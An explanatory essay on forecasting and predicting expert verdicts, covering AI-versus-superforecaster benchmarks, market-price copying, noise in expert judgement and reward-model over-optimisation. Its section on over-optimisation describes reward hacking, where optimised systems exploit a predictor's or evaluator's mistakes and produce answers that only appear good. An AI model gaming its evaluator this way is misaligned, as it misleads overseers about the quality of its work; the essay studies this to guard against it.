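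Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, but here they worked largely alone and updated little. It adds that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to research in a database. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. That objection is weaker for Cassi, which itself combines several models.

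The FutureEval contests address Good Judgment's main complaints, because the Pros made fresh forecasts on the same questions as the bots and could talk to each other. The contests produced nearly the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### How much comes from the market price?

A forecaster can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price, because every entry in the main ranking can see a price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters also saw prices. Dominus calculated the score from submitting the ten-day-old price unchanged and compared it with the published results for August 2026.

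| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price from ten days earlier | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |

The test models did little better without the market price than if they had answered 50% to every question. When given the price, they did worse than if they had copied it. These are plain models without the search tools that the best entries use, so the comparison doesn't show how Cassi would do without a price.

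Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the due date, which is newer than the price the entries had seen. But 204 of the 273 entries in the published ranking did no better than even the older price.

Only Cassi and the superforecasters seemed to beat the market, with differences in Brier score of −0.0220 and −0.0173. Neither result is secure, because 527 tests could produce a couple of wins by chance alone. Dominus answers that other people had singled out these two before the analysis. That is a good answer for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi because it was already leading on mostly the same questions.

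Many entries stay close to the market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would give nearly the same answer to those.

A Financial Times test gives more direct evidence. As Good Judgment describes it, the test compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system was as accurate as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, for example by giving a 100% chance to a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. But when the event happens, a forecast of 92% scores only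 0.0064 worse than one of 100% on the Brier score, and there have been too few decisions to show who would notice when the market is badly wrong.

A predictor that copies another forecast usually repeats its errors. Suppose a market gives an event a 30% chance when the available evidence supports 50%. A predictor whose own estimate is 50%, but which moves only a tenth of the way there from the market price, forecasts 32% and keeps nine-tenths of the error. Across many questions, its record would look almost as good as the market's, and people could mistake its forecasts for independent opinions.

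The best argument against this worry comes from judgmental bootstrapping, where equations that imitated experts were often more accurate than the experts. Imitation can remove the experts' random inconsistency, and a predictor with its own evidence can correct other mistakes. Neither corrects a mistake that the predictor shares with the expert.

An organiser can guard against copying by scoring predictors on how much they improve on whatever forecast they have seen. The 2019 experiment with Van Nostrand similarly paid forecasters for beating the running average, though this also discouraged them from sharing information.

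### How models learn from resolved questions

A language model can practise forecasting on past events from after its training data ends, because its developers already know the outcomes but the training data doesn't include them. This is much faster than waiting for future events. People can't practise in the same way because they can't forget what happened.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenForesight, a set of practice questions made from old news. One AI model read about 248,000 articles, dated from June 2023 to April 2025, and wrote three questions about each, with short answers such as a name or a place. A second model discarded unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

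When the researchers left leaked answers in the training data, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for clues in the wording. To prevent other leaks, they had the model search stored copies of the news rather than use ordinary search engines, which can return old articles that have since been updated. The model had no access to anything from the last month before a question's answer date.

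During training, the model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. It receives

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

Suppose the model's real belief is b. Its expected reward is then

b[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − b)q² = 2bq − q²,

which is highest when q equals b. The model therefore does best by stating its real belief, and at that point it expects b². An answer it considers 80% likely is worth 0.64, so it also has a reason to choose its likeliest answer.

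On hard questions, this reward is too small to be useful. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward is only 0.0025, hardly more than the zero it gets by giving any answer a probability of 0%. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this reward alone discouraged the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions. Training on correctness alone made its probabilities less reliable, so they combined the two rewards. If a right answer also earns one point, the expected reward for the 5% guess rises to 0.0525.

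The model answers each question several times, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored above its own average. Open-ended questions suit this process better than yes-or-no questions, because bad reasoning leads to the right yes-or-no answer about half the time, and training then rewards it.

After training, a small model roughly matched much larger commercial models of the time in accuracy and calibration on events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on other kinds of tests. This is mildly encouraging for predicting Samantha's verdicts. She can't provide 52,000 of them, but a model could first learn to handle uncertainty from news questions and then learn her standards from her few reviews.

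A model can practise forecasting only on events that happened after its training data ends and before the practice begins. If the data ended a year ago, no practice question can look more than a year ahead. A model whose data ended in 2001 could practise on questions that look 25 years ahead, but it would have far less text to learn from, and its developers would have to make sure that no newer text had slipped in.

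Chandak and colleagues report that their training made the model's long-range forecasts more consistent with each other. Checking for consistency can reveal some errors. If a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2035 and a 20% chance by 2040, at least one of those forecasts is wrong. But forecasts of 3% by 2035 and 5% by 2040 would be consistent even if the true chances were 30% and 40%.

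### Longer horizons and rarer events

Forecasts generally get worse as they look further ahead. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is the best argument for trusting track records on near-term questions, because skill on those questions evidently carried over to questions nearly a year away.

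However, 25 years is about 30 times as long as 300 days. Most contests are much shorter than that study. A Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and an AI system enters ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission, so its first scores there depend on events within those 50 days. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested human forecasters.

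A forecaster with a good record over two months may be no better than average over 25 years, because the two tasks require different skills. Most things stay the same over two months, so a forecaster can score well by noticing scheduled events and otherwise predicting no change, whereas over 25 years small trends add up and institutions disappear. Even so, a good short-range record shows that a person understands probabilities and changes their mind when the evidence changes, which most experts cannot show.

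Some events may be impossible to predict far ahead, however skilled the forecaster. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for politics or the economy. AI systems could help find it as they improve, because if they all stop improving at the same accuracy, the remaining error may be due to chance.

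Rare events are hard to learn about from any record. Suppose one panel gives a catastrophe a 1% chance over the next century, another gives it 10%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The first panel's forecast then implies a 99.97% chance of three years without a catastrophe, and the second's implies 99.68%. Three such years would therefore be almost no evidence about which panel is right.

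In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 38 settled questions could not show whether the superforecasters or the experts were right about extinction. Organisers can learn more from such comparisons by choosing nearer-term events on which the panels strongly disagree. If the pessimists expect several serious accidents within five years and the optimists expect none, the number of accidents in that period will be evidence about which group is right. This works only if the panels' long-range views imply different near-term forecasts, which they may not, because people can believe in a distant danger without expecting early signs of it.

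### Fast change and forecasts about AI

Forecasters with good records in other subjects have still made large mistakes about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One failure it lists is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical questions) that year. The Forecasting Research Institute also said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its own panel substantially underestimates progress.

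People disagree about whether this reveals a fault in the method. One view is that forecasters were unlucky about a single trend, and their next forecasts may be fine. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and AI results tend to be correlated. Suppose forecasters give each of ten tests a 5% chance of AI passing it in a given year. If all ten depend on the same advance, AI will pass either all of them or none. Ten wrong forecasts in one year would then be little more evidence of a fault than one.

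But the mistakes went in the same direction year after year. If each year were an independent surprise with a 5% chance, the chance of four in a row would be about one in 160,000. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the years from 2022 to 2026 count as one surprise or several. The mistakes may also come from the usual method, in which good forecasters start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little. This works badly when the pace itself is changing.

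Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said the model raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. An organiser choosing a trusted evaluator for AI questions should therefore give more weight to a candidate's record on AI questions than to their general record, even if the AI record is shorter and noisier.

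### Conditional and causal questions

Decision makers often want to know what would happen if they did something. A *conditional* question asks for the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post thought that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters. A new test was in preparation.

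A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead people about causes, as with the mask mandate in the previous section. For example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then turn into a recession whatever they did.

AI systems may be able to deal with this by making many forecasts. A system could estimate the chance of a recession for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, including the state of the economy before the election. That is too many forecasts for people but manageable for a machine. The system could then compare cases that differ only in who wins. At least one company already does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The comparison will still be wrong if the ten facts leave out something important that affects both the election and the economy.

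Nobody can rerun an election to see how much one change would have mattered, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to measure the effect. A system that confuses correlation with cause in the game would probably do the same with real policies. Success in the game would be weaker evidence of how a system would handle real policies, because the game's rules are fixed and much simpler than the world.

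### When a machine is as accurate as the expert

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. If the two are equally accurate on a question that will be settled by spring, there is little point in paying people to predict what the superforecasters would say. Predicting an expert's answer would then be worthwhile mainly for questions that no event will settle in time to be useful, including questions of merit like the ones Samantha answers.

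One serious objection is that the machines still depend on people. They read journalists' reports and market prices that partly reflect human judgement, and ForecastBench's test models were nearly useless on market questions without those prices. If everybody switched to machines, this information could get worse. FutureEval weakens the objection because its bots nearly matched the Pros without seeing their forecasts, but the bots could still read the news and perhaps find prices elsewhere. Machines and experts who are equally accurate on average can also differ greatly on particular subjects, so an organiser should check the subject at hand before dropping the expert.

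An expert has no forecasting record on questions that never settle, so it is not obvious why anyone should prefer her answer to a machine's. For a question of fact, such as how many lives a policy would have saved, the only reason to prefer her answer is her record on similar questions that did settle, and a machine's record may be as good. For a question of merit, readers may trust Samantha because they have read her reviews and share her standards. A machine's accuracy about elections and oil prices doesn't show that it shares those standards.

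## When does predicting the expert well still give the wrong answer?

A prediction that perfectly matches the expert's verdict is still wrong if the expert is wrong. Audits can't reveal this, since they only compare predictions with the expert's verdicts. Choosing the options with the highest predicted scores creates a different problem, because those tend to be the ones the predictor overrates.

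### The predictor's error and the expert's error

Write P for the prediction, J for Samantha's judgement and T for the truth. On a question of fact, T is what really happened. On a question of merit, one reasonable choice for T is the score she would settle on with unlimited time and a clear head. The prediction's error, P − T, is the sum of P − J and J − T. Squaring it and averaging over many papers gives

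mean of (P − T)² = mean of (P − J)² + mean of (J − T)² + 2 × mean of (P − J)(J − T).

Audits measure only the first term. The second term is Samantha's own error. The third term is negative when the predictor tends to differ from her in the direction of the truth.

Suppose Samantha scores every paper one point too high and a predictor matches her scores exactly. The three terms are then 0, 1 and 0. The predictor has no error when judged against Samantha's scores, but all its predictions are one point too high.

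Now suppose Samantha is right on average, but her scores vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. For a predictor who knows and reports the truth, the terms are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero. The audits show a typical error of one point even though every prediction is exactly right.

If Samantha has both faults, paying for accuracy in the audits rewards the wrong predictor. A predictor who reports one point above the truth has a mean squared error of 1 in the audits, while one who reports the truth has an error of 2. Measured against the truth, the first predictor's error is 1 and the second's is 0.

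Slides from the National Academies compare a *biased* judge, who is always 3.16 units off in the same direction, with a *noisy* one, who is right on average but whose estimates have a standard deviation of 3.16. Both have a mean squared error of 10, so someone who needs a single verdict has no reason to prefer either. The noisy judge is much better for an amplification system, because predictors who see enough of her verdicts will learn their average, which is the truth, while predictors of the biased judge will learn her bias. But when predictions are audited against the judges' actual verdicts, those for the biased judge will be perfect and those for the noisy judge will look poor. An organiser who picks an evaluator because predictors forecast her well may therefore pick the wrong one.

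### Noise limits every predictor's score

Nobody can foresee whether Samantha will be tired on the day she reads a paper. If this kind of variation has a standard deviation of 1, no predictor's mean squared error in the audits can stay below 1 for long.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book on the subject, *Noise* (2021). *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their ideas to cancer treatment, gives the formula

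system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

*Level noise* is a consistent difference between judges, as when one oncologist always marks out a larger area for radiation than another. *Pattern noise* arises when judges react differently to particular cases, such as one type of tumour. It includes *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue.

This noise limits a predictor less if the predictor knows who will judge. Suppose level noise is 0.6 points and pattern noise is 0.8, of which 0.5 is occasion noise. System noise is then 1 point. If the organiser draws a reviewer at random after the forecasts are in, even the best predictor will typically miss by a point. If everyone knows that Samantha will judge, the predictor can learn her severity and tastes, and the best predictor's typical error falls to 0.5. That halves the error in predicting the judgment, but may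 not bring the predictions any closer to the truth.

Noise is easier to measure than bias because you don't need to know the right answer. In the blog post *Noise*, Collins gives the example of a bathroom scale, which is noisy if it shows a different weight each time you step on it, whatever you really weigh. If Samantha scores some papers again after forgetting her first scores, both sets of scores contain separate noise, so the variance of the difference between them is twice the variance of the noise. Differences with a standard deviation of 1.4 points imply noise of about 1 point. A predictor with a typical audit error of 1.1 is then doing very well, because subtracting her noise leaves a squared error of only 1.1² − 1² = 0.21, or a typical error of 0.46 in predicting her average verdict.

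Collins describes pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and programmers who twice estimated the work in a project. The pathologists' two ratings correlated at 0.63 and the programmers' two estimates at 0.7. By the square-root rule that applied to grant reviewers, even a perfect predictor could correlate at only about 0.79 with a single biopsy rating and 0.84 with a single project estimate.

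Each repeat review uses an audit that could have gone to a new paper. Suppose prediction errors have a variance of 1, and half of that is noise in Samantha's reviews. The average error then has a standard error of 0.32 if she reviews ten papers once each, and 0.39 if she reviews five papers twice each. An organiser should therefore repeat only enough reviews to estimate the noise and use the remaining audits on new papers.

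### What noise audits have found

The other way to measure noise is to give several people the same case, which Kahneman and his colleagues call a *noise audit*. The gap between two people's answers is usually measured as a percentage of the average of the two answers, so quotes of $200 and $400 differ by 67%.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the results of an audit at an insurance company, and Sibony describes one at an investment firm in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. The figures for judges come from Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book.

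| Who judged | What they judged | Difference between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | Price of a policy | 55% (median) |
| Insurance claims adjusters | Payout on a claim | 43% (median) |
| Investment analysts | Value of a company | 44% (average) |
| US judges | Length of a prison sentence | 3.5 years, where the average sentence was 7 years |

Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10%. Collins reports that the differences at two financial companies were larger than expected, averaging 48% and 60%. Experienced staff differed from each other no less than inexperienced staff did.

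UBS puts the gap between two of the 208 federal judges in the sentencing study at four years. If the gap is the lower figure of 3.5 years and sentences follow a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the average sentence for a case but not the judge would still miss by about two and a half years.

Most of this evidence comes from short descriptions of invented cases, which busy people may not read carefully. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, found a better test in Poland's examination for new judges. All 232 candidates read the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write and justify a sentence, knowing their careers depended on it. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% gave a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would have chosen the same type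 of sentence only about 39% of the time. The best possible forecast for an unknown candidate would be a suspended sentence, which would be right 54% of the time.

The candidates still disagreed after more than six hours of careful work, so Samantha's 40-hour reviews might not agree with another reviewer's either. But the examination can't show whether each candidate would give the same sentence a second time, which is what matters when predicting one known judge.

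Consistent ratings can also be a poor measure of what readers want to know. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects performance, and the rest reflects the manager's severity, mood and personal reaction to the employee. If he means a quarter of the variation, even perfect predictions of the ratings would have a correlation of only 0.5 with performance.

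### Picking the highest predictions

Suppose Samantha's scores contain no errors, and she would give 8 points to ten of her 100 papers and 5 points to the other 90. A predictor correctly gives 8 to all ten good papers but also gives 8 to nine of the ordinary ones, so only 9% of its predictions are wrong. A funder who supports every paper with a predicted 8 gets 19 papers, of which nine (47%) are ordinary. Samantha's average score for the 19 papers would be 6.6 instead of 8.

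Random audits can easily miss this. If Samantha reviews ten of the 100 papers, there is a 37% chance that she finds none of the nine mistakes.

For scores that vary smoothly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula. Suppose each predicted score is the real score plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. If real scores are normally distributed too, papers with a predicted score of x have an average real score of

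m + (x − m) × V / (V + E),

where m is the mean score, V is the variance of the real scores and E is the variance of the errors. With a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 2 for the scores and 1 for the errors, papers predicted to get 9 will get 8.4 on average. If the errors are as large as the spread of the scores, they will get 7.5.

A well-calibrated predictor makes this correction in advance. Someone who can't tell the 19 promising papers apart should predict 6.6 for each, and a proper scoring rule rewards this prediction. The funder then knows what to expect, but nine of the 19 papers are still ordinary.

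Calibration stops helping when the options change. Suppose large samples have always been a sign of careful work, and the predictor has learned to give papers with large samples higher scores. Once authors know this, some will collect 50,000 answers to a badly written questionnaire. Such papers are new to the predictor, which will overrate them. Choosing the paper with the higher predicted score can then mean choosing the worse one, which can't happen under the formula above.

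### Experiments on over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how large this effect is with language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, whose verdicts were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers the large model would choose. They then had a language model write n answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. As n grew, the predicted score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

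The large model's score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks when d is α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of ten answers gains 0.90 over an average answer, the best of 100 gains 1.18 and the best of 1,000 gains 1.25, but the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

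Choosing from 100 papers is therefore a mild case. Training a system to produce high-scoring answers changes its answers much more than choosing among those it already gives, and Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall there. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models of 2022 predicted barely better than chance. Current models have learned much more before they are trained on any verdicts, so they may need fewer comparisons.

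The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a later result that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like picking the best of n. It also reports that over-optimisation occurs when developers train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model.

How far should an organiser search, given a certain number of verdicts? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model in which the quality of each option is an independent draw from a bell curve. The gain over an average option is roughly proportional to

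√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is d², the square of the distance in the previous formula. Each limit has a simple reason. Searching has diminishing returns even for someone who judges perfectly, since the best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. And in the model, comparisons reveal nothing about options that nobody compared. K grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so an organiser with ten times as many comparisons can usefully search about ten times as many options. Searching further wastes effort and risks over-optimisation.

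They tested the role of M with a much larger stand-in for the human, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the comparisons were free of noise, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain each trained model could reach. The fit was only slightly looser when they added enough noise to flip a third of the comparisons. For the smallest predictor, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain. Under either formula, the gain grows slowly with more comparisons. With the square root, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only 40%.

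Both experiments treated the stand-in's verdicts as the truth, so J and T were the same. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A system that searches for answers Samantha will like can exploit her mistakes as well as the predictor's. As the predictor improves, her mistakes cause a larger share of the damage, and audits won't detect that share.

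### Audits of the top-ranked options

If Samantha reviews ten of the 19 papers with a predicted 8, she should expect to find nearly five mistakes, compared with one if she reviews ten papers at random. If she has time for all 19, the funder can wait for her verdicts and support only the ten good papers. This saves her 81 reviews, and the funder doesn't support any paper based on a prediction alone.

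Some audits still have to go to papers with low predictions. The predictor in the example never gives a good paper a low prediction, but a real one will, and auditing only papers with high predictions can't reveal those errors. Payments also need the usual adjustment for unequal audit probabilities.

Noise in the expert's own scores causes the same problem. If she scores 50 similar papers and the funder takes the highest five, those five will mostly be papers she read on a generous day. A second, independent reading of those five would show how much of their lead was luck.

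Developers do something similar when they collect new human judgments of the answers their system has learned to give, then train a new reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to training implies that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so four rounds help twice as much as two. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each round works as well as the one before. Repeating the process also doesn't reduce the reward model's ordinary random errors.

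### Asking each predictor for two forecasts

*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests asking forecasters what they believe as well as what they think the evaluator will say. A forecaster who predicts the evaluator accurately but still disagrees understands the evaluator's reasoning and may know something the evaluator doesn't.

It is also possible that this person understands Samantha and is wrong about the subject. An organiser can find out if the truth eventually arrives for some questions, for instance when other scientists repeat a study. Let E be the forecast of Samantha's verdict and O the forecaster's own opinion. A combined estimate is

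E + w(O − E),

where w is the weight that would have worked best on the settled questions. If forecasters' own opinions were typically two points away from the forecasts of her verdicts, and the truth was on average half a point away in the same direction, w is 0.25. A paper with an E of 8 and an O of 5 would then get 7.25.

When no question ever resolves, the organiser has no basis for choosing w and, as in the tournaments on extinction, has to rely on forecasters to report their own opinions honestly. Large gaps between E and O still help the organiser decide which papers deserve a longer review. If Samantha often moves towards the forecasters after spending 40 hours on a paper she had first read for four, that is some evidence for their view.

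### Panels whose members disagree

Suppose Samantha scores papers with large samples one point too high and Daniel, another reviewer, scores them one point too low. These biases cancel in the average of their scores, which forecasters can predict as easily as a single reviewer's score. A panel of people who share Samantha's taste would reduce the noise but keep her bias. The organiser usually can't measure anyone's bias, so panel members' public disagreements are the best available guide to whether their biases differ.

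The members must score papers separately before they talk. Sibony gives the example of a group estimating inflation, in which everyone moves towards the boss's figure if the boss speaks first. Averages can also hide disagreement. If Samantha would give a paper 8 and Daniel 4, publishing both forecasts gives readers more information than publishing a 6 that neither reviewer believes, but it requires twice as many reviews.

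Opposed members also give some protection against over-optimisation. A funder can rank papers by the lower of the two predicted scores, so that a paper has to appeal to both reviewers. Machine learning researchers do this with several reward models. If three predictors each independently overrated a random tenth of the 90 ordinary papers, the chance that all three overrated a given paper would be 1 in 1,000. But real predictors share many of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it.

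### Written standards

A standard that tells reviewers what to look for makes their verdicts more alike and easier to predict. For example, *Sentence Noise and Decision Hygiene*, from SADO, a public defenders' office in Michigan, reports that sentencing guidelines in American courts reduced noise, and did so more when they were mandatory than when they were advisory.

Judges disliked them, and Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that judges find even the suggestion of uniformity threatening, partly because of a tradition that justice comes from an experienced individual. Samantha's readers may feel the same way. They trust her because she notices things that aren't on any checklist, and a complete checklist would make her unnecessary.

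A standard can also replace noise with bias. If reviewers must take off two points whenever a study has no published analysis plan, they will agree with each other but all underrate exploratory work that never needed a plan. Audits would then look better because the reviewers agree, even though their scores had become less accurate.

A gentler remedy is to compare papers instead of scoring them. Sibony argues that people agree more about which of two employees is better than about whether one of them deserves a 2 or a 4. Comparisons would remove differences in how harshly people score without telling Samantha what to value. However, the Deep Funding jurors still disagreed widely when making comparisons, especially about how many times better one option was.

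### Are the most important questions the hardest to hand over?

The 2019 experimenters worried about a venture capitalist whose crowd always predicts "no investment". This is partly a problem with how accuracy is measured. If one start-up in 100 matters more than all the rest, the crowd can have a low average error and still be wrong about that one, so an organiser should weight each error by what is at stake.

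The example also makes the crowd look less useful than it could be, because the crowd gives only a yes or a no. Suppose instead that the crowd ranks 1,000 start-ups, of which ten are worth an investment, and the investor has time to study 100. Studying 100 at random would turn up one good investment on average. If the crowd's top 100 includes six of the ten, the investor finds six, even if the crowd rated every start-up as unlikely to succeed.

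This works only if the crowd has at least some ability to recognise the valuable cases. If the best start-ups look like bad ideas to everyone except the investor, the crowd will rank them near the bottom. The language models in earlier sections had this difficulty with dissenting opinions and outstanding conference papers.

*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* contrasts asking how valuable index funds are to future philanthropists, which people can estimate with a number, with asking what new ideas could improve the long-term future. The second kind of question never reaches the ranking stage, because nobody can put a probability on an idea that nobody has had. Choosing questions because they are easy to forecast may therefore favor less important ones. The post responds that predictions with 10% of the quality at 1% of the cost could still be worth having, since they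 clear away easy questions and show which ones need a senior researcher. That is a good argument if the senior researcher spends the time saved on the hard questions.

### Who should choose the evaluator?

The differences between sentencing judges suggest that the choice of trusted evaluator can matter as much as anything the predictors do afterwards. The people who pay for the system, the people it evaluates and the people who read its results may each want a different evaluator.

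A funder spending its own money has a good claim to choose the evaluator. That claim is weaker when the verdicts affect people who never agreed to the choice, such as authors whose careers depend on the scores. Drawing the evaluator at random from a pool that both sides accept would be fairer to them, but it would bring back noise from differences in evaluators' harshness and tastes, which predictors can learn when they know who the evaluator is.

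Tests can narrow the choice of evaluator. An organiser can ask candidates the same question twice to see how much their answers vary, and can check their record on questions that have since been settled. The 2019 organisers suggested scoring evaluators on how well they predict their own later conclusions. This would expose overconfidence, but an evaluator who never changes her mind would get a perfect score. None of these tests can settle whether honest data should count for more than a large sample, because that is a question of values.

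*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests that junior researchers could demonstrate their ability by predicting senior researchers' conclusions. It compares this to a driving licence, and the scheme would help talented people who lack connections. But if organisations recruited their next evaluators from the top scorers, they would favour people who had learned to think like the previous evaluator. Samantha's successors would tend to share her blind spots and be easy to predict.

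Readers could instead choose which evaluator to trust, much as Christiano imagined each reader having a personal view of a discussion. A platform could publish predictions of how Samantha, Daniel and several others would score each paper. This suits someone deciding what to read, but a committee that has to fund one paper and reject another needs a single answer. Its members would have to agree on an evaluator, or on how to combine several, before they saw which papers each choice would favour.
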